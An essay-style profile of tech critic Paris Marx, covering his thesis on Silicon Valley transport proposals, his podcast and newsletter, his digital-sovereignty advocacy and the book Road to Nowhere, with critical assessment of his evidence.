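# Paris Marx: Canadian technology critic, podcaster and author

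## Education and first writing on technology and cities, 2015 to 2020

Paris Marx is a Canadian critic of the technology industry. He hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, writes the newsletter Disconnect, and has written two books: Road to Nowhere (2022), about Silicon Valley's plans for transport, and Hyperscale (2026), about the data centers of the largest technology companies. He argues that the problems these companies offer to solve are mostly political, and that their products tend not to address the causes. He also regularly criticizes Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

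Marx grew up in St. John's, Newfoundland. In a 2022 interview, The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 396*, he described his home as very car-centric, with a transit system that was "not very good". During a break from his bachelor's degree he travelled to 37 countries, according to a September 2018 CBC News article, and used efficient public transport for the first time. He returned to a place where people drive as arguments about Uber were intensifying, and his interests in cities and technology came together.

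### The early articles

Marx began writing in 2015, including on a blog called Radical Urbanist. Apple released its watch that year, with an Edition model priced at $10,000, and Marx wrote that the product showed Apple profiting from growing inequality. In *How I became a tech critic*, an essay published in Disconnect almost a decade later, he says he is sure that almost no one read the piece.

The following year, Marx did find readers with *How the Gig Economy Profits Off of Desperation*, an article in the San Francisco publication The Bold Italic. He asked why people keep doing gig work, which companies hand out job by job through apps to people they classify as independent contractors, when it pays so badly. Uber claimed that its drivers made $25 to $30 an hour. Marx put the figure for San Francisco drivers closer to $14, and below $12 after Uber's fees and car maintenance. Drivers had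 no say when Uber cut its fares, and any extra trips added wear to their own cars. Marx also drew on the reporter Sarah Kessler, who spent a month in 2014 working for such apps and found that couriers at the delivery company Postmates bore the losses from a flat tire or a slow shift. He argued that workers put up with these conditions because they had no other options, and that companies that profit from a bad job market have no reason to improve it.

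The article's argument is stronger than some of its evidence. To show how big the gig economy had become, Marx used an estimate that 20 to 30 percent of American workers were contractors or self-employed, which includes plumbers and consultants as well as Uber drivers. Several of the accounts of low pay came from anonymous workers. Marx also repeated, with little skepticism, a forecast of the kind he would later attack, that self-driving cars could be ready to replace Uber's drivers in less than five years.

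In *Attention, Bay Area Liberals*, written for The Bold Italic after Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017, Marx criticized the company's customers. More than 200,000 people had deleted their Uber accounts in the uproar over President Trump's travel ban, but many of them moved to Lyft, a rival that relies on the same kind of contractor. Marx complained that liberals would punish a company over sexism or immigration but not over how it treated its drivers. He cited a Pew Research survey in which ride-hailing users tended to be urban graduates under 30 earning more than $75,000, a finding he returned to in his thesis with better data.

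Marx's tone had hardened by 2019. "Uber Has Always Been a Criminal Organization", written for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, started from remarks in which Uber's new chief executive defended the Saudi government over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Marx argued that habitual law-breaking had been part of Uber's business model from the start. Jacobin's author page now lists 43 articles by Marx, and Marx's own list of outlets includes CBC News, NBC News, the Toronto Star and Wired.

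Public and press opinion moved toward Marx's views during these years. His first articles came out well before the "techlash", the turn against large technology companies that he dates to about 2018.

His own view changed too. Marx explains in the Disconnect essay that in the early years he objected to how a capitalist economy used technology but still believed it could be "a tool for liberation". He thought people might later seize it for the common good, so technology itself was the wrong main target. The 2016 article fits this description, since he grants there that automation has "many potential social benefits" and worries about the workers who lose out. Marx writes that he no longer holds his earlier belief, and he proudly calls himself a Luddite. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s; Marx uses the word for someone who opposes harmful uses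 of technology.

Marx explained some of his reasoning in an August 2022 interview, *The future of transportation beyond Silicon Valley*, when Grohmann asked him about the belief, common on parts of the left, that technology can save us. He said some technologies are tools that a different economic system could put to better use. Others, he said, have "embedded politics", meaning they build capitalist priorities into the foundations of a society, and a socialist government would have to roll them back. He added that he was not against technology as such. His views seem to have changed gradually. A university biography written shortly before his first book still described him as believing in technology's "emancipatory potential".

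### The McGill thesis

In 2018 Marx began a master's degree at McGill University in Montreal. According to Forougi in *Our Future Makers*, his writing had by then widened from cities and transport to the technology industry as a whole. The degree took him back to transport. He submitted his thesis, *Automobility realism* (Marx, 2020), in April 2020. He co-wrote one of its two main chapters with his supervisor, Kevin Manaugh.

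The thesis takes on four questions:

1. How do executives and companies describe their transport proposals, and how far have the promises come true, or how likely are they to?
2. How much does the dominance of cars shape the proposals, and what part do cars play in the imagined futures?
3. How would the proposals affect different groups, especially the people promoting them and the people with least power over planning?
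4. Do the companies' pictures of the future match their descriptions, and who would benefit from the future in the pictures?

Marx's method was critical discourse analysis, a loose set of techniques for studying how powerful groups use language to maintain inequality. He extended it to images and video. He began with the companies' websites, YouTube channels and Twitter accounts, moved on to published interviews and news coverage, and then compared the claims with research on what the technologies had done or might do. He conducted no interviews himself. Scholars in this tradition are supposed to declare their politics, and Marx candidly writes that his socialism and earlier journalism influenced his choice of topic and questions. But he gives no rule for which statements and studies he included, so readers have to judge the balance of evidence case by case.

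Marx attributes the proposals to what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls technological solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as if technology alone could solve them. Someone selling a product describes the problem so that the product is the answer. Marx tests five such answers in the thesis: electric cars, ride-hailing, self-driving cars, flying cars, and tunnels for cars.

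Ride-hailing is the best test, because by 2020 the services had been running for about a decade and researchers had measured their effects. Kalanick had promised that Uber would serve everyone and cost less than owning a car. He also said "there would be no traffic" if every car were on Uber.

A survey by Clewlow and Mishra of seven large American cities found that 36 percent of people aged 18 to 29 used ride-hailing, compared with 4 percent of those 65 and over, and that more than half of users earned above $75,000. In Toronto, people aged 60 and over accounted for 2 percent of ride-hailing trips.

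Whether ride-hailing adds traffic depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled. In a Boston survey, 42 percent would have taken public transport, 12 percent would have walked or cycled, and 5 percent would not have made the trip. About 59 percent of the rides therefore added a car trip, and the seven-city survey gave a range of 49 to 61 percent. Drivers also travel without passengers between rides and on the way to pickups. The consultant Bruce Schaller calculated that replacing one mile of personal driving with a private ride-hailing trip adds an average of 2.8 miles of driving. Shared rides, which companies presented as the remedy, still add 2.6 miles.

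Erhardt and colleagues found that the hours vehicles lost to delay in San Francisco rose 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, and estimated that they would have risen 22 percent without ride-hailing. Average speeds fell 13 percent, compared with 4 percent in the model without ride-hailing. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, so investors were paying for part of each trip, and the low fares that drew people in were not a sign of efficiency.

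Marx also reports a contrary study, in which Malalgoda and Lim found no significant effect of ride-hailing on public transport use and thought the effectiveness of the transit systems better explained its decline. Marx replies that Malalgoda and Lim ignored congestion, which makes buses less reliable. This is a good reply, because if Uber's cars slow the buses down, some of Uber's effect will appear in the statistics as bad bus service. But it doesn't show how large the effect is. Marx also argues in the thesis that poorer passengers end up with worse service, but infers this from congestion, without measurements of their journeys.

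Marx accepts that electric cars will be one element of a cleaner system, but he objects to how much they leave unchanged. Tires, brakes and road dust already produced more than 90 percent of the larger airborne particles (PM10) from traffic, and electric cars, being heavier, produce about as much PM10 as conventional cars. Experts in the Nordic countries complained that subsidies went mainly to richer buyers. Marx also cites an estimate that demand for cobalt, lithium and nickel would far exceed economically viable reserves without heavy recycling. That estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the size of viable reserves depends on prices and on how hard companies search.

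Marx had less evidence to assess on self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had predicted in 2012 that they would be carrying passengers in under five years, a deadline that had passed. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her nearly six seconds before the impact, but Uber had not programmed the system to look for pedestrians outside designated crossings. Marx concluded that no evidence supported the promise to eliminate road deaths. His conclusion applies to April 2020, when, as he notes, self-driving cars were not yet carrying passengers on any significant scale.

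The flying cars and the tunnels hardly existed, so Marx examined what their promoters showed the public. Uber's website had displayed 15 designs for "Skyports", the hubs for an air taxi service it planned to open in 2023. Only two appeared to stand in urban areas, six included large highways, and three showed public transport. Musk had first responded to critics of his tunnels by promising platforms that would carry up to 16 pedestrians or cyclists and take priority over cars. By the time his Boring Company had a contract in Las Vegas, the plan had become an underground road for Teslas.

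Marx concludes that the benefits go mostly to people who are already well off. The proposals focus on congestion, the problem with cars that a rich driver in Los Angeles notices every day. They do much less to address the 1.35 million road deaths worldwide each year, pollution, or suburbs where nobody can reach a shop without driving.

### Automobility realism

Marx's thesis takes its title from "automobility realism", his term for a limit on the imagination that he uses to explain why people with so much money and freedom keep proposing more cars. He adapts the term from "capitalist realism", which the British critic Mark Fisher used in a 2009 book for a pervasive sense that no alternative to capitalism is possible, one that constrains thought as much as action. Marx applies the idea to automobility, the whole system that has grown up around the private car, including roads, suburbs, laws,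 industries and habits. He takes from the sociologist John Urry the point that this system generates the conditions for its own growth. Highways produce suburbs, and suburbs make cars necessary. People who live inside the system, Marx argues, come to picture the future as the present with better cars.

He thinks it affects executives more than most, because the system treats them well. Here he borrows from the transit planner Jarrett Walker, whose term "elite projection" describes fortunate people's belief that whatever suits them is good for everyone. He also draws on the philosopher André Gorz, who argued in 1973 that the car is a luxury that stops working once everybody has one. If Gorz is right, a tunnel or an air taxi can only help while few people use it.

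This is the weakest part of the thesis, because a simpler explanation covers the same facts. Tesla sells cars and Uber sells rides in them, so their bosses would promote a future full of cars whether or not they could imagine another. Marx anticipates this objection and answers that the executives' minds are subject to the same barriers as everyone else's, so that profit is a by-product "rather than a conscious effort". But he supports this with theory, and it is hard to see how promotional videos could show what somebody is *unable* to imagine. In his own account of the early twentieth century, people in the car industry knew exactly what they wanted when they campaigned to push pedestrians off the streets.

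Some of his evidence also counts against the idea. Airbus and the Chinese company EHang were designing similar aircraft in the same car-dominated world, but their pictures mainly showed dense cities. The thesis closes with Paris, Milan and New York giving street space to walkers and cyclists during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so at least some officials could imagine streets with fewer cars.

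The concept might be more useful if Marx applied it to the reporters and city politicians who heard Musk's pitch. They were not selling tunnels, yet many took his seriously, and a habit of seeing cars as inevitable could help explain why. Marx complains about uncritical coverage and asks journalists to put harder questions earlier, but does not study the coverage systematically. The findings about ride-hailing do not depend on the concept, because delays in San Francisco grew regardless of what Kalanick was thinking.

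Marx's advice to policymakers is deliberately unglamorous. He wants them to put services within walking or cycling distance of homes, invest in transit, and take road space away from cars. He also wants different stories about the future and finds them in the science fiction of Ursula K. Le Guin, whose imagined city of Omelas has trains and trams but no cars.

Marx launched his podcast in 2020 and turned the thesis into Road to Nowhere. He also started a doctorate in Media, Film, and Television at the University of Auckland in New Zealand, according to McMaster University's *Paris Marx*, the biography from shortly before the book. He studied technology leaders' broader visions of the future, whom those visions would serve, and how they compare with alternatives centered on the working class. It is unclear whether he finished, as the biography on his current website mentions only the master's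 degree from McGill.

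## Tech Won't Save Us and Disconnect, 2020 to 2026

Tech Won't Save Us began in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown and the month Marx submitted his thesis. The podcast let him ask the harder questions he had wanted journalists to ask. Its stated aim is to offer what listeners are unlikely to hear on other technology podcasts or find in most of the technology press. Marx acknowledges that some coverage is critical, but thinks far more of it is still enthusiastic.

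Every Thursday on *Tech Won't Save Us*, Marx interviews a guest, often for about an hour. The Nation's page for the show describes the guests as experts, and they include reporters, academics, authors and campaigners. In spring 2026, according to The Nation, he spoke to Katie J. Wells about companies turning nurses into gig workers, Tom Mullaney about chatbots in schools, and Karl Bode about journalists who simply repeat what chief executives say. The conversation with Wells returned to the subject of his 2016 article on gig work. All three guests are critics of what they came to discuss, so listeners hear in detail what has gone wrong but little from the companies themselves.

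Marx asks listeners to fund the show through Patreon, arguing that venture capitalists won't pay for criticism of the technology industry. Supporters get access to a chat server, a mention on the show and stickers. The show may also earn money from advertising, since The Nation's copy of it invites inquiries from advertisers.

### Growth, audience and reception

The podcast catalog My Podcast Data dates the hundredth episode of *Tech Won't Save Us* to February 3, 2022. The 300th followed on October 30, 2025, and episode 351, *Too Much Computer* (Marx, 2026), on October 22, 2026. In that episode, the writer Ingrid Burrington took over as interviewer and asked Marx about Hyperscale. The show has averaged about one episode a week for six and a half years.

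The show has appeared in The Nation, a progressive American magazine, since 2023. The magazine's page for Marx dates from March 8 of that year. The Nation presents the show as its own podcast, while according to the 2026 episode notes on TuneIn, Marx makes it "in partnership with" the magazine. The show also belongs to the Harbinger Media Network, a group of left-wing Canadian podcasts.

Most episodes stand alone, but Marx has also made series. The fourth part of *Data Vampires Redux*, on data centers, was episode 347. In March 2025, he and Rachel Gilmore started Campaign Cops, a five-week series about the Canadian election. Marx put the first episode in his own feed and sent listeners to Gilmore's YouTube channel for the rest, according to Metacast's *Tech Won't Save Us* listing.

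System Crash, his second podcast, was a weekly news show with the technology journalist Brian Merchant. They released a trailer on November 19, 2024, and the first episode three days later. Marx told readers of Disconnect (2024) that the early episodes covered Trump's alliance with Musk, the state of OpenAI, and the cryptocurrency industry's influence on the American election. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast System Crash* lists 39 entries including the trailer, about nine months' worth at a weekly pace. The hosts then put the show on hiatus because they had too many other projects.

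The best available audience figures come from Mohrbooks Literary Agency's *Hyperscale* page, which offers the book to publishers. It claims 25,000 listeners per podcast episode and a reach of more than 10,000 people for the newsletter. The agency does not explain how they were counted, and it had a reason to choose flattering numbers. Apple's rankings are at least independent of Marx, but they change quickly. My Podcast Data's *Tech Won't Save Us* page shows the podcast climbing from 33rd to 18th among technology shows in Canada over three days in June 2026, so a single day's position is a poor measure of audience size.

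Marx's biographies regularly call the podcast "award-winning". Neither the show's own description nor his biography in Disconnect names the award, so it is hard to give the phrase much weight.

Reviewers have mostly liked the show for its skepticism. In 2022, Mashable called it "a healthy counter dose to the nauseating tech utopia idealism" that surrounds Silicon Valley. The New York Times included it in a June 2023 list of podcasts about AI, which the Oman Observer ran as *6 podcasts to make sense of AI* (2023). Podcast Review's *Best tech podcasts* compared it with other technology shows, arguing that many examine the consequences of a product but few ask whether the product counts as progress or whether the industry's larger aims are good. EnterpriseAM called the podcast left-leaning but found that it "doesn't rely on sensationalism".

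The investor Jason Calacanis, who co-hosts the podcast All-In, was critical: "Too cynical. Far, far too cynical." Marx includes the remark, with a crying emoji, among the endorsements on Disconnect's welcome page.

### Disconnect

Marx had previously written a newsletter called *Radical Urbanist*, the same name as his old blog. It went out free every Sunday, with news about technology and livable cities. Reletter's page for it shows 91 issues. He ended it about two and a half years before starting Disconnect, so roughly when the podcast was getting established.

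Disconnect launched in February 2023 and covers the technology industry as a whole. In *Welcome to Disconnect*, his announcement on Mastodon, Marx explained that after seven years as a freelancer he was tired of pitching articles, defending his perspective to editors and chasing payments. He also had a list of subjects he had struggled to place. Everything was free for the first month.

Since then he has kept some posts for paying readers. Under his plan for 2025, free subscribers get a weekly analysis. Paying subscribers also get occasional further analyses, a monthly selection of other people's articles, a quarterly list of forthcoming books, and a diary about his work, including research for the book on data centers.

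Marx's newsletter, Disconnect, has moved three times between Substack and Ghost. It started on Substack, a newsletter platform that also recommends writers to one another's readers. In early 2024, after the technology newsletter Platformer sent Substack a list of Nazi and far-right publications on its service, Substack removed five small ones and said its content policy would not change. Marx moved Disconnect to Ghost, a rival whose software lets writers run their own newsletter sites.

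Growth then nearly stopped. Other writers, including Max Read, had refused to leave Substack because its network brought them new subscribers to replace the ones who cancelled. Marx had assumed they were unwilling to make a hard choice. Ten months later he conceded that Read was right and went back to Substack for 2025.

The newsletter stayed on Substack for nine months. In Disconnect's *Ghosting Substack*, Marx reported that it had grown faster there than on Ghost, but not by enough to justify giving 10 percent of his subscription income to a company he found abhorrent. He had already decided to leave at the new year, but brought the move forward after Substack promoted a Nazi publication to users through push notifications at the end of July. Ghost also appealed to him because he was by then trying to stop using American technology companies, and it operates mostly from Britain and is legally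 registered in Singapore.

### Digital sovereignty

Since 2025, Marx has mainly argued in Disconnect that countries should end their dependence on those companies. Marx calls this goal digital sovereignty, meaning a country's or public's control over the digital services and infrastructure it depends on.

In Disconnect's *Why we must reclaim digital sovereignty*, Marx writes that in the mid-twentieth century some countries saw IBM as a tool of American power, and governments limited foreign ownership in important industries. The internet arrived when deregulation was in fashion, and American diplomats pressed other governments to leave it alone. American companies had a head start and came to dominate.

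For a long time, relying on US technology seemed to have few drawbacks for other countries. Marx argues in Disconnect's *Why I'm getting off US tech* that Trump's second term made the drawbacks clear. The administration threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services or enforced rules on American platforms. It restricted exports of computer chips, even to countries that considered themselves close allies. People also began to fear that a deepening trade war could cut governments off from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which many of them use to run their systems.

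In *We Need to Cut Our Dependence on US Tech*, the podcast's 300th episode, Marx pointed to the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Trump imposed sanctions on Khan, and Microsoft cancelled his email service. The case is strong evidence that Washington can act against a foreign official through an American company, but weaker evidence that it would shut off a whole country's cloud services, since that would frighten the companies' customers elsewhere.

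Marx's public alternative comes largely from *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand and colleagues, 2024), a white paper that lists him and four academics as lead authors. The project grew out of a letter about large technology companies' conduct in Brazil, and the group collected contributions from more than 40 people and organizations in under two months.

The paper uses the word "stack" for the layers of technology behind any digital service, from undersea cables and data centers up to the software people use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control almost 70 percent of the cloud market, so a local company with a good product usually ends up renting computers from one of them. The plan is to replace the stack from the bottom:

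1. Governments build public data centers together, and non-profit international consortia run them.
2. New public institutions, with representatives of states and civil society, provide basic platforms such as search engines and AI models.
3. Companies sell other services in a public marketplace that runs on this infrastructure, without locking customers in.
4. Governments buy from the marketplace and end their contracts with the largest technology companies as soon as they legally can.

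Government purchasing is probably the most practical part of this. A new service struggles to attract its first users, as Marx discovered on a small scale when he left Substack, but a state can bring many users at once by changing its own contracts.

The white paper also calls for tougher competition policy, but not as a complete solution. Google's search engine improves as more people use it, so breaking it up could make searching worse. The paper recommends either regulating such a service like a water company or, preferably, offering a public one.

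The paper accepts that most countries could not afford the investment alone, and proposes that they share the cost and tax the large companies' revenues wherever those companies operate. It does not estimate the total cost or how much the taxes would raise, so readers cannot tell whether the plan is affordable.

A more serious objection is that governments could abuse what they build. The plan would give them a role in running search engines and a "golden share" in important digital companies, which can outvote all other shares in certain circumstances. A public institution would hold anonymous data about a country's residents, with their permission. In *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Agency*, Akash Kapur of the think tank New America raises a related worry, that digital sovereignty in general could undermine the autonomy it promises. Kapur prefers a principle that gives weight to individuals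 and communities as well as states.

Rikap and colleagues anticipate the danger and want multilateral institutions that no single government controls, a say for citizens in how public technology develops, and an enforceable agreement against using digital technology for surveillance. Marx adds in Disconnect that people who treat government as the threat to rights often excuse corporations. He has a point about corporations, but the safeguards depend on cooperation from the governments they are supposed to restrain. Rikap and colleagues say that divisions and corporate lobbying weaken the United Nations, the natural home for the project. They suggest that willing countries start without the rest, which is more realistic but leaves fewer outsiders to check what each government does.

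Marx has also tried to reduce his own dependence on US technology. His Disconnect guide *Getting off US tech*, which he published in July 2025 and last updated on September 2, 2026, recommends alternatives suited to people without technical skills. He uses the Swiss company Proton for email and passwords, the Norwegian browser Vivaldi, and the French search engine Qwant. He tells readers to give up Uber and call a taxi. He still has a Mac and an iPhone, mainly uses the American network Bluesky for social media, and often needs WhatsApp when he travels.

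Some of these compromises, which the guide openly describes, help explain why Marx wants governments involved. Many services from outside the United States run on servers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and almost every alternative search engine takes at least some results from Google or Bing. Consumers who switch apps still have no say over the infrastructure those apps rely on. In a September 2026 interview, Politechs' *Alternatives* (2026), Marx still argued for an international effort to build a new technology stack for the public good.

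Belshaw, a paying Disconnect subscriber, doubts that the guide will persuade many people. In *The uncomfortable truth about getting people off US tech*, Belshaw argues that people use what their friends use, and that most readers will close a list of 50 alternatives and go back to Instagram. They switch when a crisis makes staying feel dangerous. After WhatsApp announced in January 2021 that users would have to share data with Facebook, downloads of the messaging app Signal rose by around 5,000 percent in a week. Belshaw had spent years asking relatives to try Signal before an aunt suggested it.

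Marx had already conceded part of this. In Disconnect's *We need to reassess our relationship to digital tech*, he says he is skeptical that individual action can force change, but hopes that if enough people switch, governments will see that they should do more. Belshaw's objection also has less force against the white paper, because a health ministry can change its cloud provider without persuading anyone's friends or relatives to switch. But the objection describes Marx's own behavior fairly well. He disliked Substack, went back because the readers were there, and left earlier than planned when a scandal made staying intolerable.

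## Road to Nowhere and the argument about transport, 2022

Verso published *Road to Nowhere: What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong about the Future of Transportation* in July 2022. Marx told Grohmann that he knew of good books on Uber and on Tesla, but none that looked at everything the industry was proposing for transport. Much of the book's material came from his thesis. He added scooters and bikes rented by app, sidewalk delivery robots, and much more history, because he wanted readers to see that people had deliberately built the system Silicon Valley was offering to fix.

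### The argument of the book

Marx opens the book at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, where General Motors showed visitors a future of suburbs and highways, with cars guided by radio signals and generous space for pedestrians. The suburbs and highways were built, but without that space for pedestrians. *Transit Democracy* (2022), a favorable review in Protean, explains that Marx thinks the companies behind this vision made the future happen rather than predicting it.

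He then goes back to the 1910s and 1920s, relying heavily on the historian Peter Norton. Pedestrians, cyclists, carriages and streetcars shared city streets, and children played in them. Cars belonged to a rich minority and killed a lot of people, many of them children. Residents held funeral parades and put up monuments to the dead. In 1919, Detroit officials ordered City Hall and every school to ring their bells twice on any day when someone died.

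Marx argues that the car industry won because so many other businesses stood to gain. Interviewed by Brian Merchant for the podcast episode *Tech Won't Fix the Transport System*, Marx lists oil companies, parts suppliers, builders and property developers. Unions joined them because car factories provided good jobs. Governments changed the rules of the street, subsidized driving and paid for highways, and the suburbs that followed made cars a necessity. Few companies profit from a good bus service, so public transport had no alliance of the same size.

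This explains the laws and the highways well, but it is less able to explain why millions of people bought cars once they could afford them, since Marx himself says that a car let its owner travel faster and reach places other city residents could not.

Road to Nowhere connects Silicon Valley with what Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named the Californian Ideology, a mix of 1960s counterculture and free-market economics. Its followers expect technology and entrepreneurs to solve social problems, and tend to forget how much government money went into building the computer industry. Marx argues that this belief lets executives avoid asking why a problem exists. He says they also generalize from their own lives, a habit he had written about in his thesis as "elite projection."

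The products usually put an app between people and something they could already use. Uber is a taxi service with a new way to call the taxi. Many cities had bike-sharing before rental scooters arrived, and frequent riders would save money by buying a scooter. The company collects a fee and some data each time. None of this requires fewer cars, and a business that earns money from car trips has little incentive to reduce them.

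Marx thinks the worst effect is distraction, because a politician who expects self-driving cars in five years has an excuse not to pay for buses now. He says the Koch brothers, billionaires who fund libertarian causes, used the prospect of self-driving cars to campaign against a ballot measure on transit funding in Nashville. The example shows that opponents of transit found the promise useful, but not that it changed the outcome of the vote.

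In the Gizmodo interview *Silicon Valley’s Push Into Transportation Has Been a Miserable Failure*, Marx said that North America will have cars for a long time and that as many as possible should be electric. His biggest concern is the supply chain for electric car batteries. Companies extract lithium by pumping up salty water and letting it evaporate, which can draw fresh water away from nearby communities. Carmakers were also promoting electric pickups, whose larger batteries need more materials.

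Marx largely repeats the remedies from his thesis, with more examples. Oslo and Paris have taken street space from cars, and Paris aims to put daily necessities within 15 minutes of every home. Marx considers neither city's efforts sufficient. He also points to the Netherlands, where cities were tearing down buildings for roads in the 1970s until campaigners, including the group Stop the Child Murder, won a transport policy that favored cycling. He told Forougi that housing protections have to come with better transit, because otherwise rents rise and push out residents.

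He is much less keen on congestion pricing, which charges drivers to enter busy areas. In The Overhead Wire's *Tech Won’t Save Transportation*, he argued that such charges can hurt the people least able to pay, and cited France's yellow vest protests as a warning. The comparison is poor because the yellow vests objected to a fuel tax that people in places without buses could not avoid, while a city-center charge applies where the alternatives to driving are best. The charge would also raise money for the buses he wants.

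### Reviews

Most reviewers liked *Road to Nowhere*, and most were writing for publications likely to agree with it. Protean, for example, describes itself as leftist. Green European Journal's reviewer shared Marx's view of Teslas, calling them "status symbols rather than tools to save the planet". The planning website Planetizen listed the book among the top urban planning books of 2022, and Marx quotes its praise on the book's website.

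Loeb made the most specific complaint in a mainly admiring review, *Where We're Going, We'll Still Probably Need Roads*, objecting that Marx spends little time on earlier critics of technology. Marx briefly discusses Jane Jacobs and Murray Bookchin but neglects Lewis Mumford, who wrote several books on technology and cities. Loeb, then a doctoral student in the history of technology, thought these writers would have helped Marx examine ideologies of technology that predate Silicon Valley.

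The omission matters because if highway planners in the 1950s had the same faith in technology without venture capital or a counterculture, the Californian Ideology explains less than Marx thinks. Loeb also expected left-wing readers to welcome the attacks on Musk but bristle at Marx's refusal to treat electric cars as a solution.

### Uber's promises

In *Road to Nowhere*, Marx disputes Travis Kalanick's account of the jitneys, private cars that carried passengers for about a nickel in the early years of the automobile. Kalanick liked to compare Uber to them, and said that powerful streetcar bosses had them regulated off the road, depriving America of a future of shared cars. Marx found that streetcar companies paid taxes, maintained the roads and sometimes provided street lighting under their contracts with cities, while jitneys took their passengers and contributed nothing. When cities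 asked the jitney drivers to pay their share, most were barely breaking even and gave up.

Uber also lost money, but its investors covered the losses, and libertarian groups that had campaigned against taxi regulation since the 1990s supported it. Those regulations limited the number of taxis in a city, which held down traffic and protected drivers' earnings. Uber persuaded cities to treat it as a new kind of company, exempt from the limit. Marx attributes everything that followed to this one change. With no limit, there were more cars, so passengers waited less, traffic got worse and each driver had more competition.

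The evidence on traffic is much the same as in the thesis. Marx says that Uber subsidized drivers' earnings at first to attract them, but soon reduced the subsidies. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and their supporters put $200 million into Proposition 22, a successful California ballot measure that made their drivers independent contractors. It guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on a job, but not for time spent waiting for one.

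Uber has done better than Marx expected. In 2022 he told Gizmodo that its model was "always precarious" because it was no better than what it had replaced. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, and California's highest court upheld Proposition 22. But Marx had noticed that Uber was improving its results by raising fares and giving drivers a smaller share. A company can become profitable that way without keeping its promises on traffic or pay.

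### Self-driving taxis

Events since 2022 have weakened the book's skepticism about self-driving cars more than its other arguments. Marx told Gizmodo that the cars seemed unlikely ever to have the wide-ranging effects that companies had promised, and he had good reason to think so. Companies had missed their deadlines, Uber had sold its self-driving unit after the fatal crash in Arizona, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had settled for cars that work only inside a defined area. Marx treated this limit as an admission of defeat, but it turned out to be a practical way to run a taxi service.

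In February 2026, Waymo announced that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and had provided 15 million during 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo researchers, compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

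A company's study of its own cars deserves some suspicion, though these differences are large. But American drivers kill roughly one person every 80 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is still too few to compare death rates.

Waymo's rivals have followed the pattern in the book more closely. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, about a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Tesla's robotaxis started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, years after Musk first promised the service, and each car had an employee aboard to monitor the driving.

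Safer cars can still make traffic worse. Treehugger's *'Road to Nowhere' Shows How Silicon Valley Gets Cities and Transportation Wrong* (2022) recalls that a decade earlier the consensus was that people would share small, slow self-driving cars, and that cities would need about a tenth as many cars. But a Waymo taxi takes up as much road as an Uber and also drives empty between passengers. In *Tesla's robotaxi will make your commute worse* (2024), the transport engineer Samaranayake urged Musk to concentrate on Tesla's larger Robovan.

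Marx has not softened his criticism. The description of The Nation's *Silicon Valley Doesn't Know What Makes a Good City* (2025), a podcast episode he made with the writer Joanne McNeil, says robotaxis recycle "disproven claims" about transport. That is reasonable about congestion but no longer about safety, though in 2020 Marx could truthfully write that the companies had no evidence of it.

### Musk's tunnels and the Hyperloop

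Musk hated sitting in traffic in Los Angeles. He first suggested adding a second level to highways and then, through the Boring Company, digging tunnels for cars. Marx objects that new road space tends to attract new traffic. Musk says this effect, called induced demand, does not exist.

Marx was also struck by how easily cities accepted the idea. Fort Lauderdale, Florida, approached the company about a train tunnel to replace an old bridge, and signed an agreement for a tunnel that would take Teslas to the beach. In April 2022, investors put $675 million into the company at a valuation of nearly $5.7 billion, according to Fortune (2022). The Las Vegas tunnels, which Marx called a glorified Disneyland ride, still carry people in Teslas. Two parallel 35.3-mile tunnels planned between Washington and Baltimore were never built, according to Washingtonian (2026).

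That plan was for a Hyperloop, Musk's 2013 proposal to send passengers in pods through tubes with most of the air removed. The original route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, at up to about 700 miles per hour. Musk wanted a pod to leave every 30 seconds, but Fortune (2015) pointed out that a pod at full speed would need at least 70 seconds to stop, so if one failed, the next would hit it. With safe gaps, the system would carry only about a tenth as many people as high-speed rail.

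Marx's skepticism has held up better on the hyperloop than anywhere else in *Road to Nowhere*. Hyperloop One, the best-known company trying to build the system, closed at the end of 2023. In *The Hyperloop*, Smil (2025) calls the proposal an overhyped version of a 200-year-old dream. Supporters were still promising London to Paris in under half an hour when Rutgers Bloustein School's *London to Paris in 20 minutes?* (2026) appeared, but nobody has opened a passenger line.

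### The Time article and the high-speed rail dispute

In *Elon Musk Is Convinced He's the Future*, an article for Time on August 8, 2022, Marx argued that admiration for Musk had let him escape scrutiny. Tesla's Model 3 was supposed to cost $35,000 but started at $46,990. Black workers at its California factory had described racist abuse. Musk kept misleading people about how well Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, could drive.

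Most of the attention went to one sentence, in which Marx wrote that Musk had admitted to his biographer, Ashlee Vance, that the Hyperloop was "all about" getting legislators to cancel California's high-speed rail, and that Musk had no plans to build the Hyperloop. News sites including SFist (2022) reported the claim.

The passage came from Vance's 2015 biography, and Marx had already posted it on Twitter in 2019, in a thread about how much he disliked the book. He told The Overhead Wire that the post got a little attention then and far more in 2022 because the public had turned against Musk.

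Jalopnik's *Did Musk Propose Hyperloop to Stop California High-Speed Rail?* reprints the passage. Vance writes that Musk "seemed" to have proposed the Hyperloop to make the public and legislators rethink the train. In Vance's account, Musk did not intend to build it, but wanted to show that more creative ideas existed and hoped the state would cancel the train. Vance adds that Musk "said as much" in emails and phone calls, but quotes him only on being too busy with SpaceX and Tesla to take on a Hyperloop.

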